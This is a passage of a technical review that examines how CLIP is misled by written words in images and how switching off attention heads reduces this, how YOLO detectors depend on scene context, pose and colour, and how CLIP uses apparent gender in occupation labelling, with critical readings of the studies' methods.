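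The object probe improved gradually from layer to layer. The word probe did poorly in the first half of the network, then improved abruptly in the second half and exceeded 99% accuracy at the last layer. This pattern held for all five model sizes, from ViT-B to ViT-bigG. Accuracy rose after the attention steps and usually fell after the other processing steps, which suggested that the text information came from attention.

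Each attention step consists of several *attention heads*, which work in parallel and each move different information between the patches and the summary token. To find the heads that focus on text, Hufe and colleagues added text to the bottom two rows of patches in 10,000 photographs and computed a *typographic attention score* for each head:

$$T_{i,\ell}=\sum_{x}\frac{\sum_{t\in\text{text}}A_{i,\ell,t}(x)}{\sum_{t}A_{i,\ell,t}(x)}$$

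Here $A_{i,\ell,t}(x)$ is the attention from the summary token to patch $t$ of image $x$ in head $i of layer $\ell$. The fraction is the share of patch attention that goes to text. If a head assigns 0.42 to the text patches, 0.28 to the other patches and 0.30 to the summary token itself, the share is 0.42/0.70, or 60%. A few heads, all in the second half of the network, scored far above the rest. The word probe began to improve rapidly only after the layers that contained these heads.

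A head can attend to text without affecting the answer, so Hufe and colleagues selected heads by switching them off:

1. Rank all heads by their typographic attention score.
2. Switch off the highest-ranked head that has not yet been tried, by setting its contribution to the summary token to zero. Keep the heads selected so far switched off too.
3. If accuracy on the pictures with wrong words does not improve, switch the head back on and try the next one. Stop after ten such failures in a row.
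4. If it does improve, select the head, provided that accuracy on ordinary pictures stays within 1 percentage point of the original model's. Otherwise, stop.

The procedure selected between 4.5% and 10.1% of the heads. The table shows accuracy before and after switching them off. The last column covers a separate test in which the model matches a picture of a word to the right word in a short list.

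| Model | Heads switched off | Ordinary pictures | Pictures with a wrong word | Reading test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 8 of 144 | 74.4% → 75.0% | 46.9% → 66.8% | 55.5% → 25.0% |
| ViT-L | 29 of 288 | 79.8% → 79.5% | 51.9% → 72.2% | 65.8% → 35.5% |
| ViT-H | 24 of 384 | 83.7% → 83.4% | 54.1% → 75.3% | 63.5% → 51.3% |
| ViT-G | 29 of 480 | 83.2% → 82.6% | 46.7% → 68.8% | 65.1% → 51.4% |
| ViT-bigG | 26 of 576 | 85.1% → 84.7% | 61.9% → 78.6% | 74.8% → 54.5% |

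Accuracy on the pictures with wrong words rose by up to 22.06 percentage points, and accuracy on ordinary pictures never fell by as much as 1 point. Accuracy also rose by 9 to 31 points on three sets of photographs with real notes, so the heads do more than detect one style of computer-added text.

In another experiment, Hufe and colleagues left the selected heads on but varied how much of their attention went to the patches. The more attention the patches received, the higher the probability CLIP gave to the printed word. This result and the gains from switching the heads off are together strong evidence that these heads help cause the errors. A probe alone could only have shown that information about the word was present.

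The selected heads account for only part of the effect. For comparison, the researchers blurred any text that a detector found in each picture. This raised accuracy on the pictures with wrong words to between 68.5% and 80.8%, and for every model it worked better than switching off heads. The difference was 11 points for ViT-G. Accuracy on the blurred pictures was still about 4 to 6 points lower than on the originals, probably in part because the text had covered some of the object.

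### The skin-lesion test

Hufe and colleagues applied the same method to WhyLesionCLIP, a model based on CLIP that classifies images of skin lesions. On a melanoma dataset, adding misleading text lowered its accuracy from 84.1% to 62.1%. Switching off the selected heads raised accuracy on the altered images to 81.4% and left accuracy on the unaltered images almost unchanged, at 84.4%. On a second dataset, also used to tell benign from malignant lesions, accuracy fell from 77.8% to 55.2% and recovered to 70.9%. On two datasets with more diagnostic categories, the gains were only 5 to 7 percentage points.

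The researchers added the text themselves, so the test doesn't show how often misleading words appear in real images of skin lesions. Text, such as the "R" markers on X-rays, is common in some other medical images.

### Finding the heads without labels

Dyslexify needs pictures with known classes because it measures accuracy after every change. In *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits*, Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026) presented a method that can work without known classes. They also argued that attention is an imperfect guide, since a head may attend to a text patch but pass on something other than the text.

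Their method breaks the output of each head into many *features*, of which only a few are active for any one picture. It then collects the pictures that activate each feature most strongly. For a feature that responds to Siamese cats, these pictures look alike. For a feature that responds to text, they may show a camera lens, a book and a perfume bottle, with nothing in common except the lettering. The *Clarity Score* measures this as the average cosine similarity between the CLIP embeddings $e_1,\dots,e_N$ of the pictures:

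$$\mathrm{CS}=\frac{1}{N(N-1)}\sum_{i\neq j}\cos(e_i,e_j)$$

A head is likely to carry text information if the average score of its features is unusually low for its layer. Liu and colleagues also used the *Text Attribution Score*, which estimates how much more strongly a feature would respond if the head paid more attention to text patches. In the selected heads, the summary token then attends only to itself, so it receives no information from the patches.

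The table gives average accuracy over five CLIP models. RTA-100, Disentangling and PAINT are mostly photographs of objects with misleading notes. An image-editing model added the text to the pictures in the last column.

| Method | Ordinary pictures | RTA-100 | Disentangling | PAINT | Edited pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original models | 81.5% | 55.1% | 45.6% | 55.1% | 57.7% |
| Dyslexify | 81.3% | 66.1% | 63.7% | 70.9% | 71.4% |
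| Clarity Score | 80.5% | 69.9% | 82.4% | 70.9% | 75.3% |
| Text Attribution Score | 81.1% | 70.8% | 75.8% | 71.6% | 76.7% |

The new method is better overall, but by less than its headline gain of 46.9 points, which is for one model on Disentangling, a dataset of fewer than 200 pictures. The Dyslexify results in the table come from a rerun by Liu and colleagues. The originally published results are higher, at 68.5% on RTA-100, 70.7% on Disentangling and 72.2% on PAINT. Only the Clarity Score version works entirely without labels, and with it the largest model, ViT-bigG, lost 3.3 points on ordinary pictures.

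Liu and colleagues reduced that loss to 0.4 points by switching off a head only when its output was unusually strong, though they used labelled pictures to set the threshold. They also tested 20 random sets of heads in each model, each set the same size as the chosen one. On average, switching off a random set changed accuracy on pictures with added text by −5.1 to +7.9 points, while switching off the heads with low Clarity Scores raised it by 12.8 to 23.3 points. The choice of heads therefore matters, although for ViT-bigG the best random set did almost as well as the chosen one.

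### The cost of a model that cannot read

All five models in the Dyslexify tests became much worse at reading, by 12 to 31 points with the short word list. Liu and colleagues did not measure this loss for their method, which probably has the same problem. When they replaced real words with scrambled letters, the Text Attribution Score ranked the heads in nearly the same order for ViT-B. The heads seem to respond to the shapes of letters, so switching them off removes the effect of helpful words as well as misleading ones. Switching off a head only when its output is strong protects pictures without text, but not a picture of a medicine bottle whose label is the best evidence of what it contains.

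Written words can make CLIP more accurate when they match the image. *Pixels still beat text*, a researcher's blog post from 2021, reports that CLIP correctly classified 87% of the small pictures in CIFAR-10, a standard ten-class test set. When the researcher pasted the correct handwritten class name onto each picture, accuracy rose to 100%. Text is a core feature when someone is sorting book covers or searching for a shop by name, so a CLIP model that ignored it would be worse at those tasks.

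Blurring the text leaves the model unchanged, so the same CLIP model can read book covers in one application and classify skin lesions without reading in another. However, the second application has to run a text detector on every picture. Switching off heads avoids this extra work, but both head-based methods protect only the summary token, so text can still reach systems such as LLaVA through the patches.

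## How much do YOLO detectors depend on the surrounding scene?

YOLO detectors can find most objects without their usual surroundings, but an unfamiliar scene can make them miss more. The size of the increase depends heavily on the test. In the largest recent test, the medium-sized YOLO26 model, YOLO26M, missed 159% more objects on new backgrounds by one measure, 24% more by another and 15% fewer by a third.

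### Hiding the background or the object

*Evaluating Context for Deep Object Detectors* (Kayhan and van Gemert, 2022) compares three detectors with different access to the surrounding scene. R-CNN crops each candidate region from the image before its network processes it, so the network gets no information from outside the region. Faster R-CNN processes the whole image first and then crops regions from the resulting features, which already carry some information about the surroundings. YOLOv3 processes the whole image without cropping regions at any stage.

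They first trained small networks of each design on artificial pictures. The top-left quarter showed either a pullover or a shirt, which the network had to tell apart, and the other three quarters showed other clothes and accessories. In one version, pullovers always appeared with the same three neighbours and shirts with three others. The YOLO-like network was 100% accurate on new pictures with the same arrangement, but its accuracy fell to 0% when the researchers swapped the neighbours. The R-CNN-like network scored 87.9% on both arrangements. A YOLO-like network trained without any neighbours reached 86.9%, so the garments were recognisable by themselves, but the neighbours were a more reliable guide during training.

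In real photographs, objects and their surroundings are rarely perfectly correlated. Kayhan and van Gemert blacked out everything outside an object's bounding box in COCO photographs, then restored the surroundings a few pixels at a time. YOLOv3's accuracy peaked at 87% with 100 pixels of surroundings on each side, and fell when they restored more. Without any surroundings, its accuracy on baseball gloves, handbags and books dropped by more than 65%, but it recognised cats, beds and giraffes more accurately than in the full picture.

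Context both helps and misleads detectors. It helps most when the object is small, blurred or partly hidden, according to *Context in object detection* (Jamali, Davidsson and colleagues, 2025), a review of more than 265 publications.

Kayhan and van Gemert also blacked out the object and left the scene visible. YOLOv3 did 4.7% better with the object hidden than with the surroundings hidden. It still recognised many of the hidden traffic lights, and it recognised televisions 3.5% better when they were hidden.

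The black mask probably explains some of this. A black rectangle in a living room looks like a switched-off television. The mask also keeps the object's size and proportions, and a tall, narrow rectangle above a street suggests a traffic light. R-CNN, which stretched every black rectangle to the same square and had no surrounding scene as input, did no better than random guessing. The opposite test, which blacks out the background, has a similar problem because the resulting images look unlike anything in YOLOv3's training data.

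### The ContextShift benchmark

Zlotnikov and colleagues published a much larger test, ContextShift, in June 2026. They started with 4,952 photographs from COCO and made a dataset of 131,885 images, of which 24,121 are unaltered copies. They tested YOLO26M and four other detectors: Faster R-CNN, Deformable DETR, RF-DETR and D-FINE. There were three types of change:

- **Geometric changes.** They rotated, shrank, enlarged or moved one object, and an image-editing model filled the hole it left.
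- **Plain backgrounds.** They cut out the labelled objects and replaced everything else with a single colour, a smooth gradient or blurry noise.
- **Natural backgrounds.** They pasted the objects onto photographs from Places365, a collection of about 1.8 million pictures sorted into 365 types of scene. They generated these images during testing, so the dataset's total does not include them.

The table shows how YOLO26M's results changed relative to the original photographs, at a confidence threshold of 0.25. The AP column gives average AP as a percentage of its value on the originals. The results for plain backgrounds cover all objects in the image, while those for the other changes cover only the object under test.

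| Change | Misses | False positives | All predictions | AP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object moved | −0.2% | −25.9% | −5.7% | 102% |
| Object enlarged | −9.6% | −2.9% | +3.0% | 106% |
| Object shrunk | +119.2% | −25.5% | −19.2% | 81% |
| Object rotated | +86.9% | +1.6% | −29.3% | 61% |
| Single colour | −2.7% | −40.0% | −9.2% | 105% |
| Smooth gradient | +9.3% | −40.6% | −14.4% | 95% |
| Blurry noise | +10.8% | −48.3% | −17.0% | 96% |
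| Natural background, one object in the photograph | +158.6% | −47.8% | −36.3% | 93% |
| Natural background, all photographs | +23.5% | −15.8% | −13.2% | 92% |

Zlotnikov and colleagues describe the geometric changes as changes of context because they alter how the object relates to the scene. Shrinking and rotating also alter the object's appearance, since shrinking removes detail and rotating changes the outline and the direction of the edges. Moving the object is a better test of context alone. It barely changed how many objects YOLO26M missed, but the other four detectors missed 9% to 41% more.

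YOLO26M's results on plain backgrounds suggest that it rarely needs the scene. It missed slightly fewer objects against a single colour than in the original photographs. YOLOv3's results on black backgrounds were very different, but the tests also differed. In ContextShift, the other labelled objects stayed in the picture and could still provide context, and cutting each object out along its outline may have made its shape easier to detect.

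Natural backgrounds caused more misses than plain ones. This may be because the object doesn't fit the new scene, or because the scene's textures make the object harder to separate from the background, regardless of what the scene shows. Blurry noise, which doesn't show a scene, still increased misses by 10.8%.

### Measuring whether an object fits a scene

To separate these explanations, Zlotnikov and colleagues needed a measure of how well an object and a scene go together. They used *normalised pointwise mutual information* (NPMI), which compares how often the two occur together with how often they would do so by chance:

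$$\mathrm{NPMI}(o,p)=\frac{\log_2 P(o,p)-\log_2\big(P(o)\,P(p)\big)}{-\log_2 P(o,p)}$$

Here $P(o)$ is the share of images that contain object $o$, $P(p)$ is the share that show scene $p$, and $P(o,p)$ is the share with both. Suppose one image in 8 contains a dog, one in 8 shows a park, and one in 32 has both. Chance alone would give one in 64, so dogs and parks occur together twice as often as expected. The numerator is $\log_2 2 = 1$ and the denominator is $\log_2 32 = 5$, so NPMI is 0.2.

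NPMI is 1 if the object and scene only appear together, 0 if they are independent, and close to −1 if they almost never appear together. Pizza scores +0.87 with a pizzeria, about 0 with an indoor pub, and −0.18 with a zen garden.

The shares come from running YOLO-World, a detector that finds objects by name, on the Places365 photographs. YOLO-World may itself rely on context. If it tends to miss pizzas in gardens, the measure will understate how compatible pizzas and gardens are.

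### How large is the effect on natural backgrounds?

The 158.6% increase in misses comes from 1,079 photographs that each contain a single object from one of 30 classes, such as cars, dogs and chairs. Zlotnikov and colleagues gave each object 30 new backgrounds, from poor matches to good ones. When they used all 4,952 photographs and counted one randomly chosen object in each, the increase was only 23.5%.

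These two figures may overstate the difference in added misses, because both are relative to the number of misses in the original photographs. For example, a rise from 5 to 13 misses per 100 objects is an increase of 160%, and a rise from 35 to 43 is an increase of 23%, but both add 8 misses. YOLO26M probably missed few objects in the original photographs with only one labelled object, because that object is often large and clear.

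The headline figures are also averages over the NPMI scale, which gives rare, extreme pairings a lot of weight. In the candidate analysis described below, for example, the most compatible fifth of pairs takes up about 60% of the scale.

Zlotnikov and colleagues repeated the test with two other measures of compatibility. One compared the spelling of the object's and scene's names, which is unrelated to their appearance, so the backgrounds were effectively random. YOLO26M missed 70.7% more objects than in the original photographs. The other measure used how often the object and scene occur together in COCO, without correcting for how common each is. With this measure, YOLO26M missed 14.9% fewer objects than in the originals, and two of the other detectors also missed fewer.

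The total number of predictions fell by about 40% in both tests, but the results for misses don't support Zlotnikov and colleagues' conclusion that natural backgrounds suppress detections whichever measure one uses. The total may have fallen simply because the researchers chose backgrounds without detectable objects. The original scenes contained more things that could trigger a false positive, so some of the 47.8% drop in false positives results from that choice.

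### Why AP hides the misses

YOLO26M's misses rose by 158.6%, but its AP fell by only 7%. AP combines precision and recall, so an improvement in one can hide a decline in the other.

A detector can miss more objects on new backgrounds while its AP stays the same. Suppose a test set has 20 objects. The detector finds 18 of them, and about 83% of its detections are correct at every point in the ranking, so its AP is about 0.90 × 0.83, or 0.75. On new backgrounds it finds only 15 objects but makes no false detections, so its AP is 0.75 × 1, or 0.75 again. If the objects are pedestrians, the increase from two misses to five matters more than the drop in false detections.

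### Low confidence or no box at all?

A detector can miss an object because it scores the right box just below the confidence threshold, or because it produces no suitable box at all. Lowering the threshold can recover the object only in the first case.

To tell these apart, Zlotnikov and colleagues looked for any box with a score of at least 0.01 and an IoU of at least 0.5 with the object. They measured how the share of objects with such a box changed on natural backgrounds. For objects that had one before and after the background change, they also compared the highest scores. The results below are averages over the five detectors, with object-background pairs sorted into fifths by NPMI.

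| Compatibility | NPMI | Objects with a matching box | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest fifth | −0.40 to −0.19 | −22.5% | −3.34% |
| Second | −0.19 to −0.11 | −7.3% | +0.26% |
| Middle | −0.11 to −0.05 | −3.6% | +0.84% |
| Fourth | −0.05 to 0.04 | −5.9% | +0.66% |
| Highest fifth | 0.04 to 0.74 | −9.9% | −0.57% |

In the least compatible scenes, the detectors lost more than a fifth of their matching boxes, but the confidence of the remaining boxes barely changed. Lowering the confidence threshold would therefore recover only some of the missing objects, and it would be hard to tell from the remaining boxes that anything was wrong.

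However, the confidence figure leaves out the objects whose scores fell the most. If an object's score falls from 0.60 to 0.005, the object counts as having no box, and its score doesn't enter the average. The distinction between a missing box and a low-scoring one is especially blurred for YOLO26, because the network outputs a box at every position whatever the picture shows. "No matching box" may mean that a suitable box exists but has a score close to zero.

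### Why do detectors do best in middling scenes?

The detectors did best in scenes near the middle of the compatibility scale rather than in the most compatible ones, so they don't seem to rely simply on familiar scenes. Zlotnikov and colleagues suggest that the detectors learn specific arrangements, such as where a car usually stands on a street and how large it looks there. A pasted car may match the type of scene but have the wrong position, size or lighting for it.

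The same pattern could come from a different mix of objects at the top of the scale, which common objects can't reach. If people appear in 40% of images, for example, and each scene type makes up one image in 365, even a scene that always contains people has an NPMI of only about 0.16 with "person". The top of the scale must therefore consist of objects tied to a few scenes, and these may be harder to detect for other reasons.

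Pasting itself could explain part of the effect. Zlotnikov and colleagues tried five ways of blending objects into the background, from plain pasting to heavy smoothing and brightness correction. The method changed the size of the effect but not the shape of the curve. Objects in the middle fifth were pasted the same way and lost only 3.6% of their matching boxes, so pasting alone probably doesn't explain a loss of 22.5%. It could still cause larger losses in incompatible scenes, where the lighting and perspective are more likely to be wrong.

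Unaltered photographs avoid the pasting problem. Zlotnikov and colleagues used a classifier to label the scene in each original COCO photograph, then sorted 36,335 objects into fifths by how compatible they were with their scene. All five detectors again did best in the middle fifth. Compared with that fifth, they missed 29% to 66% more objects in the least compatible fifth and 8% to 23% more in the most compatible.

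But each fifth now contains different objects. A small object in the distance may be both unusual for the scene and hard to detect. Size made a large difference on ContextShift's noise backgrounds, where the share of objects with a matching box fell by 22.0% for objects smaller than 32 by 32 pixels, but by 8.4% overall. Comparing objects of the same class and similar size would show how much of the pattern remains. The results for the least compatible scenes are more convincing because the pasted and unaltered images agree there despite having different weaknesses. The decline in the most compatible scenes is smaller and easier to explain by differences in the objects they contain.

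Vonder Haar, Elvira and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring the Impact of Scene Level Objects on Object Detection*, also compared different photographs. They trained a YOLOv8 model to detect six types of emergency vehicle and tested it on four sets of 43 photographs. It detected 63% of the vehicles in an ordinary set, 83% when every photograph included a building, 56% when every photograph included a person, and 66% when every photograph included both. With about 50 vehicles per set, the 7-point drop with people could easily be chance. They concluded that buildings contributed to the detections, but the model did hardly better with both buildings and people than in the ordinary set, and the photographs with buildings may just have shown the vehicles more clearly. Removing the buildings from the same photographs would be a better test.

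### Retraining YOLO26M on altered images

If a detector misses objects because it has learned to expect them in certain scenes, training it on unusual combinations of objects and scenes should help. Zlotnikov and colleagues retrained YOLO26M on COCO's 118,000 training photographs, then trained further versions with about 11,000 altered images added, using one type of alteration per version. They tested all the versions on 990 other photographs.

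On unaltered photographs, the versions trained with new natural backgrounds or geometric changes missed 8.9% to 21.1% fewer objects than the baseline. Training with noise backgrounds reduced misses by 22.0%. AP rose from 0.877 to between 0.888 and 0.904.

These gains are less convincing than they look, because the retrained models also made 22% to 36% more predictions and the results don't include a count of false positives. With new natural backgrounds, for example, misses per image fell from 0.123 to 0.101 while predictions rose by 36.1%. In every version, AP and misses per image add up to exactly 1, which suggests that they are the shares of objects found and missed. If so, the model trained with natural backgrounds found only 2.5% more objects, and nearly all its extra predictions must be something else, such as false positives or second boxes around the same object. Lowering the baseline's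 confidence threshold might have had a similar effect. A fair comparison would test every model at the same number of false positives.

The retraining was meant to improve detection on new backgrounds, but it also did little for that. Training on natural backgrounds raised AP on new ones from 34.6% to 38.5% of its level on ordinary photographs. Both figures are far below the 93% in the earlier test, so the two tests are evidently not comparable. Including rotated objects in the training images helped more, raising the corresponding figure for rotated objects from 59.4% to 82.3%.

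Zlotnikov and colleagues also report that training on new backgrounds improved results on the other types of change by 11.3 points. But that is the difference between the retrained model's average over those four types and the baseline's average over all five, including new backgrounds, where every model did worst. On the same four types, the retrained model averages 88.0% and the baseline 87.2%, a gain of less than 1 point.

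### COCO-O

*COCO-O* (Mao, Chen and colleagues, 2023) was one of the main tests of detectors on unfamiliar pictures before ContextShift. Its 6,782 images, collected from the internet, contain 26,624 labelled objects from COCO's classes and fall into six categories: bad weather, paintings, handmade objects, cartoons, tattoos and sketches. The AP of a standard Faster R-CNN fell from 37.4 on COCO to an average of 16.4 on COCO-O, ranging from 25.1 in bad weather to 9.8 on sketches.

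A low score on COCO-O doesn't show that a detector relies on the scene, because the objects change too. A sketched dog usually has an unusual background, but it also has no fur or colour. Zlotnikov and colleagues tested five detectors on both COCO-O and ContextShift. All five lost about half of their AP on COCO-O, but on natural backgrounds in ContextShift the increase in misses ranged from 23.5% for YOLO26M to 71.8% for Faster R-CNN. Detectors with similar losses on COCO-O can therefore respond very differently to a new background.

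*DINOv3* (2025) reports that a detector built on a 7-billion-parameter network scored 66.4 on COCO-O, about the same as on COCO. The training data may have included pictures similar to those in COCO-O, as Mao and colleagues warned about earlier large models. Smaller detectors still do poorly on COCO-O, and their uncertainty estimates may not reflect this. *Monte Carlo Stochastic Depth for Uncertainty Estimation in Deep Learning* (2026) found that the uncertainty of YOLOv8x, the largest YOLOv8 model, barely changed on COCO-O even when its detection performance collapsed.

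### Colour

Few researchers have changed only an object's colour and measured the effect on a YOLO model. Riya, Hoque and colleagues (2023) came closest in *Effects of Real-Life Traffic Sign Alteration on YOLOv7*. They trained YOLOv7 to detect four classes, including stop signs and speed limit signs, and then altered the signs' colour, shape and text. The model labelled both a green octagonal stop sign and a red octagon reading "KFC" as stop signs, each with more than 80% confidence. Its confidence in stop and speed limit signs dropped most as the researchers removed red. The model therefore used both shape and colour, but in these examples it could recognise a stop sign without the usual colour or word. The ordinary test set contained only nine stop signs, so the results may not apply to other models.

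The same model also detected traffic signs printed on people's clothes with high confidence. Riya and colleagues considered this a weakness, because a car shouldn't stop for a sign on a T-shirt. A model that depended more on the scene might have ignored the printed signs, but it might also have missed real signs in unusual places.

An object's colour can also affect detection because of its contrast with the background. *Plastic Contaminant Detection in Aerial Imagery of Cotton Fields with Deep Learning* (2022) reports that four sizes of YOLOv5 were all significantly more accurate on white plastic bags than on brown ones. Brown bags may be harder to see against soil and dry plants.

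*Black-box Explanation of Object Detectors via Saliency Maps* (2020) describes a more controlled test, in which researchers added a coloured dot to every fire hydrant and stop sign in YOLOv3's training data. Moving the dot in a test picture could then cause a miss, a false detection or a box of the wrong size. However, the model didn't depend entirely on the dots. In one picture, it mistook a blue sign with a yellow dot for a stop sign, but still found the real stop sign without using the dot.

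### Pose

The evidence on pose is stronger. In ContextShift, rotating an object increased YOLO26M's misses by 86.9%. Across the detectors, performance fell sharply at 45 and 90 degrees and partly recovered at 180, where vertical edges stay vertical and horizontal edges stay horizontal. Turning an object around its vertical axis is a milder change, because photographs show most objects from several sides. In *Strike (with) a Pose* (2018), YOLOv3 correctly labelled 93.8% of computer-generated views of this type, but the researchers tested only 13 objects, which they chose because YOLOv3 detected them well. The direction an object faces can still matter for particular classes, such as cyclists in YOLOv8, which a later section covers.

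People vary in pose as well as direction. In *Auditing Quality Filters for Long-Tail Human Data Curation*, Agarwal, Sekar and Vemula (2026) tested how pose affects detection using computer-generated construction sites. They trained YOLO11s, a small version of YOLO11, on 200 real images from construction sites. They then generated 200 scenes, first with everyone standing and then with poses taken from real footage, including kneeling and bending. The cameras, lighting and workers' positions stayed the same. The detector found 54.6% of the 968 workers when they were standing, and its detection rate was about 17 percentage points lower when they were in the other poses.

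A kneeling person also fills fewer pixels, so the researchers tested the effect of height on 130 people who were clear of the image edges and mostly clear of each other. The gap for this group was 29.2 points. It shrank to 17.7 when they made the standing figures as short as the posed ones, and to 24.6 when they made the posed figures as tall as the standing ones. Height explains less than half of the gap. The rest could come from the body's outline or from how much of the body is visible.

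Since the scene stayed the same, this failure has little to do with the background. It also matters when comparing miss rates between groups of pedestrians, because groups can differ in how often they sit, bend or crouch. The absolute numbers may not apply to real sites, because replacing one set of standing computer-generated people with another changed the share detected by about 17 percentage points, as much as changing their pose did.

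## Do these models use gender, race or age as cues?

CLIP uses apparent gender as a cue when it names people's occupations, but there is less evidence that it uses age or race this way. Pedestrian detectors, including a YOLO model, miss children far more often than adults, though this is probably partly because children are smaller.

The CLIP finding shows attribute reliance, and the detector finding shows a performance disparity. Most studies measure disparities because sorting photographs by group is much easier than changing only a person's apparent age.

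### The 2021 audit of CLIP

*Evaluating CLIP* (Agarwal, Krueger and colleagues, 2021) tested how OpenAI's ViT-L/14 classified 10,000 photographs from FairFace, a set of faces labelled by race, gender and age. Each correct class combined a race with a gender. The researchers added four non-human classes, such as "animal" and "gorilla", and three crime-related ones: "thief", "criminal" and "suspicious person".

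CLIP put 4.9% of the faces in a non-human class. The rate was 14.4% for Black people and below 8% for every other racial group. CLIP put 16.5% of men and 9.8% of women in a crime-related class. The rate for crime-related classes was highest for White people (24.9%) and lowest for East Asian people (1.3%).

These disparities depend heavily on the list of classes. CLIP has to choose one class, so it labels a face "criminal" whenever no other class's text fits better. The original list had no class for children. When the researchers added "child", the share of 10- to 19-year-olds placed in a non-human or crime-related class fell from 29.5% to 14.7%, while the share for people in their thirties fell only from 13.9% to 13.4%. The high crime-related rate for White faces might have a similar cause if web captions seldom mention that someone is White.

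Agarwal and colleagues also tested photographs of members of the US Congress, who all have the same job. When they counted every label that CLIP gave a probability of at least 0.5%, "nanny" and "housekeeper" appeared for women, and "prisoner" and "mobster" for men. With a threshold of 4%, the top labels for both were words like "lawmaker" and "legislator". The women and men also differed in hair and clothing, so this test can't show which of these features CLIP used.

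### Occupation tests with generated pictures

A better test changes the person's apparent gender and keeps the rest of the picture the same. In *GenderBias-VL*, Xiao, Liu and colleagues (2024) generated pictures of men and women in 177 occupations, then used an editing model to swap each person's apparent gender, producing 5,924 pairs. They showed the pictures to chatbots that accept images and asked them to choose between two occupations, such as chief executive and executive secretary.

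Changing a person's gender in a picture measures how much a model relies on gender, provided that the editing changed little else. With mPLUG-Owl2, one of the more accurate chatbots, this shifted the probabilities for occupations by 5.8 percentage points on average, and by 31.5 points for the most affected pair of occupations. Such chatbots typically use CLIP's image encoder, but their language models have also learned associations, so we can't tell from this result how much of the effect comes from CLIP.

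In *Debiasing CLIP*, Yeo, Mao and colleagues (2025) tested three CLIP models on pictures from this collection. For each picture, the models chose between the right occupation and one associated with the opposite gender, such as pilot and flight attendant. They were much more accurate for male lawyers than for female ones, but accurate for legal secretaries of both genders. Gender gaps in accuracy were also large for chief executives and security guards, and were generally larger for occupations in which most workers are men.

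The gap in accuracy between pictures of men and women, ignoring its direction, averaged 12.9 to 16.3 points across the occupations tested, depending on the model. Chance explains part of this gap, because each occupation had only about 17 pictures per gender. With so few pictures, even a model that was 90% accurate for both genders would have an average gap of around 8 points. But chance can't explain the ten largest gaps, which averaged 54.7 to 74.0 points.

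These gaps are disparities too. Yeo and colleagues used about as many pictures as there are pairs, which suggests they took only one picture from each pair. If so, the male and female lawyers come from separately generated pictures that may differ in clothing or setting. Xiao and colleagues had also used a CLIP model to discard pictures in which the gender was unclear, so the effect may be smaller in ordinary photographs.

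Gender doesn't matter in every task. Yeo and colleagues left out CelebA, the hair-colour test described earlier, because they found that CLIP showed no significant gender bias on it without further training.

### Correcting the attention heads

To find out what caused the gaps, Yeo and colleagues looked for the attention heads responsible and changed their output:

1. For each picture, they found the head with the largest direct effect on the difference between the scores of the two occupations.
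2. They took pictures that go against the stereotype, such as female lawyers, and compared those that CLIP got wrong with those it got right. Heads that mattered more in the wrong answers were suspected of carrying gender. Heads that mattered more in the right answers probably carried evidence about the occupation.
3. They switched off the suspected heads by replacing their output with its average over the dataset.
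4. They asked GPT-4o to list visual differences between the two occupations, and strengthened the parts of the occupation heads' output that matched those descriptions.

The table shows the average gap for the ten occupations with the largest gaps, in percentage points.

| Model | Original | Suspected heads switched off | Full correction | Full correction on random heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 74.0 | 43.9 | 10.0 | 30.5 |
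| ViT-L/14 | 54.7 | 43.7 | 18.0 | 35.3 |
| ViT-H/14 | 67.7 | 59.5 | 27.4 | 33.4 |

The full correction greatly reduced the gaps, but so did applying it to randomly chosen heads. Much of the improvement therefore doesn't depend on finding the right heads, especially in the largest model. A gap can also shrink because the model gets worse for men, and the correction can lower accuracy. On Waterbirds, applying it to random heads lowered the ViT-B/16's worst-group accuracy from 49.7% to 36.9%. Switching off the suspected heads without strengthening any others is a clearer test of reliance. This reduced the gaps by 8 to 30 points, but the researchers didn't compare it with switching off random heads.

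The researchers also tested the suspected heads by having CLIP search FairFace for texts such as "A photo of a criminal person" and "A photo of a smart person". They measured how far the top 1,000 results departed from an equal split between men and women. With ViT-B/16, the smallest model, one gender made up roughly 68% of the results before they switched off the heads and 59% after. The larger models changed much less. The ViT-B/16 result is useful evidence because the researchers had found that model's heads using generated pictures of workers, not real faces.

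### Which heads carry gender and age?

*Locating Demographic Bias at the Attention-Head Level in CLIP's Vision Encoder* (Yasser, Phunjanna and colleagues, 2026) used 25,416 real photographs of people in 42 occupations from FACET, a dataset with labels for perceived gender, age and skin tone. The CLIP model tested, a ViT-L/14 trained on LAION-2B, named the right occupation for 64.3% of the photographs.

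The model's answers differed significantly by gender in 19 occupations and by age in 7. It labelled 78.2% of female doctors as nurses, compared with 39.4% of male doctors.

They then ranked the heads by comparing their output with texts:

1. They wrote five texts for each occupation and each group, such as "Woman" and "Female person", and averaged their embeddings.
2. For each head, they averaged its output over all photographs of an occupation. They computed the cosine similarity of this average with the text embedding for the occupation and with the one for each group.
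3. They selected a head if its output was clearly more similar to one group's texts than to any other's, and also had some similarity to the occupation's texts.
4. They tried 2,400 combinations of thresholds for these two conditions. They kept the one that reduced bias most when they switched off the selected heads, as long as accuracy didn't fall.

This identified four heads for gender out of the model's 384. The table shows how switching them off changed the answers for 180 male and 179 female doctors.

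| Heads switched off | Men labelled doctor | Men labelled nurse | Women labelled doctor | Women labelled nurse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.2% | 39.4% | 13.4% | 78.2% |
| One head in the last layer | 38.3% | 37.8% | 26.3% | 60.9% |
| All four | 38.3% | 36.7% | 29.6% | 55.3% |

A single head accounts for most of the change. Switching it off hardly changed the results for men, so it didn't simply make "doctor" a more likely answer overall. This is good evidence that the model uses something closely tied to apparent gender, though the head could also respond to hairstyles or clothes that are more common among women doctors. The model's accuracy on nurses fell by 5.4 points, because the same signal had helped it recognise the many nurses who are women.

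To measure the overall effect, Yasser and colleagues used Cramér's V, which is 0 when the model's answers are distributed in the same way for every group and 1 when they are as different as possible:

$$V=\sqrt{\frac{\chi^2}{N\,(\min(G,K)-1)}}$$

$N$ is the number of photographs, $G$ the number of groups and $K$ the number of possible answers. $\chi^2$ measures how far the counts are from those expected if group and answer were unrelated. If a model labelled 60 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women as doctors, and the rest as nurses, $\chi^2$ would be 8 and V would be 0.2.

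Switching off the four heads lowered the overall V from 0.381 to 0.362. Switching off four random heads from the same layers left it at 0.381 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.002 over ten attempts. The random heads didn't benefit from a search over 2,400 settings, but that probably doesn't explain such a large difference.

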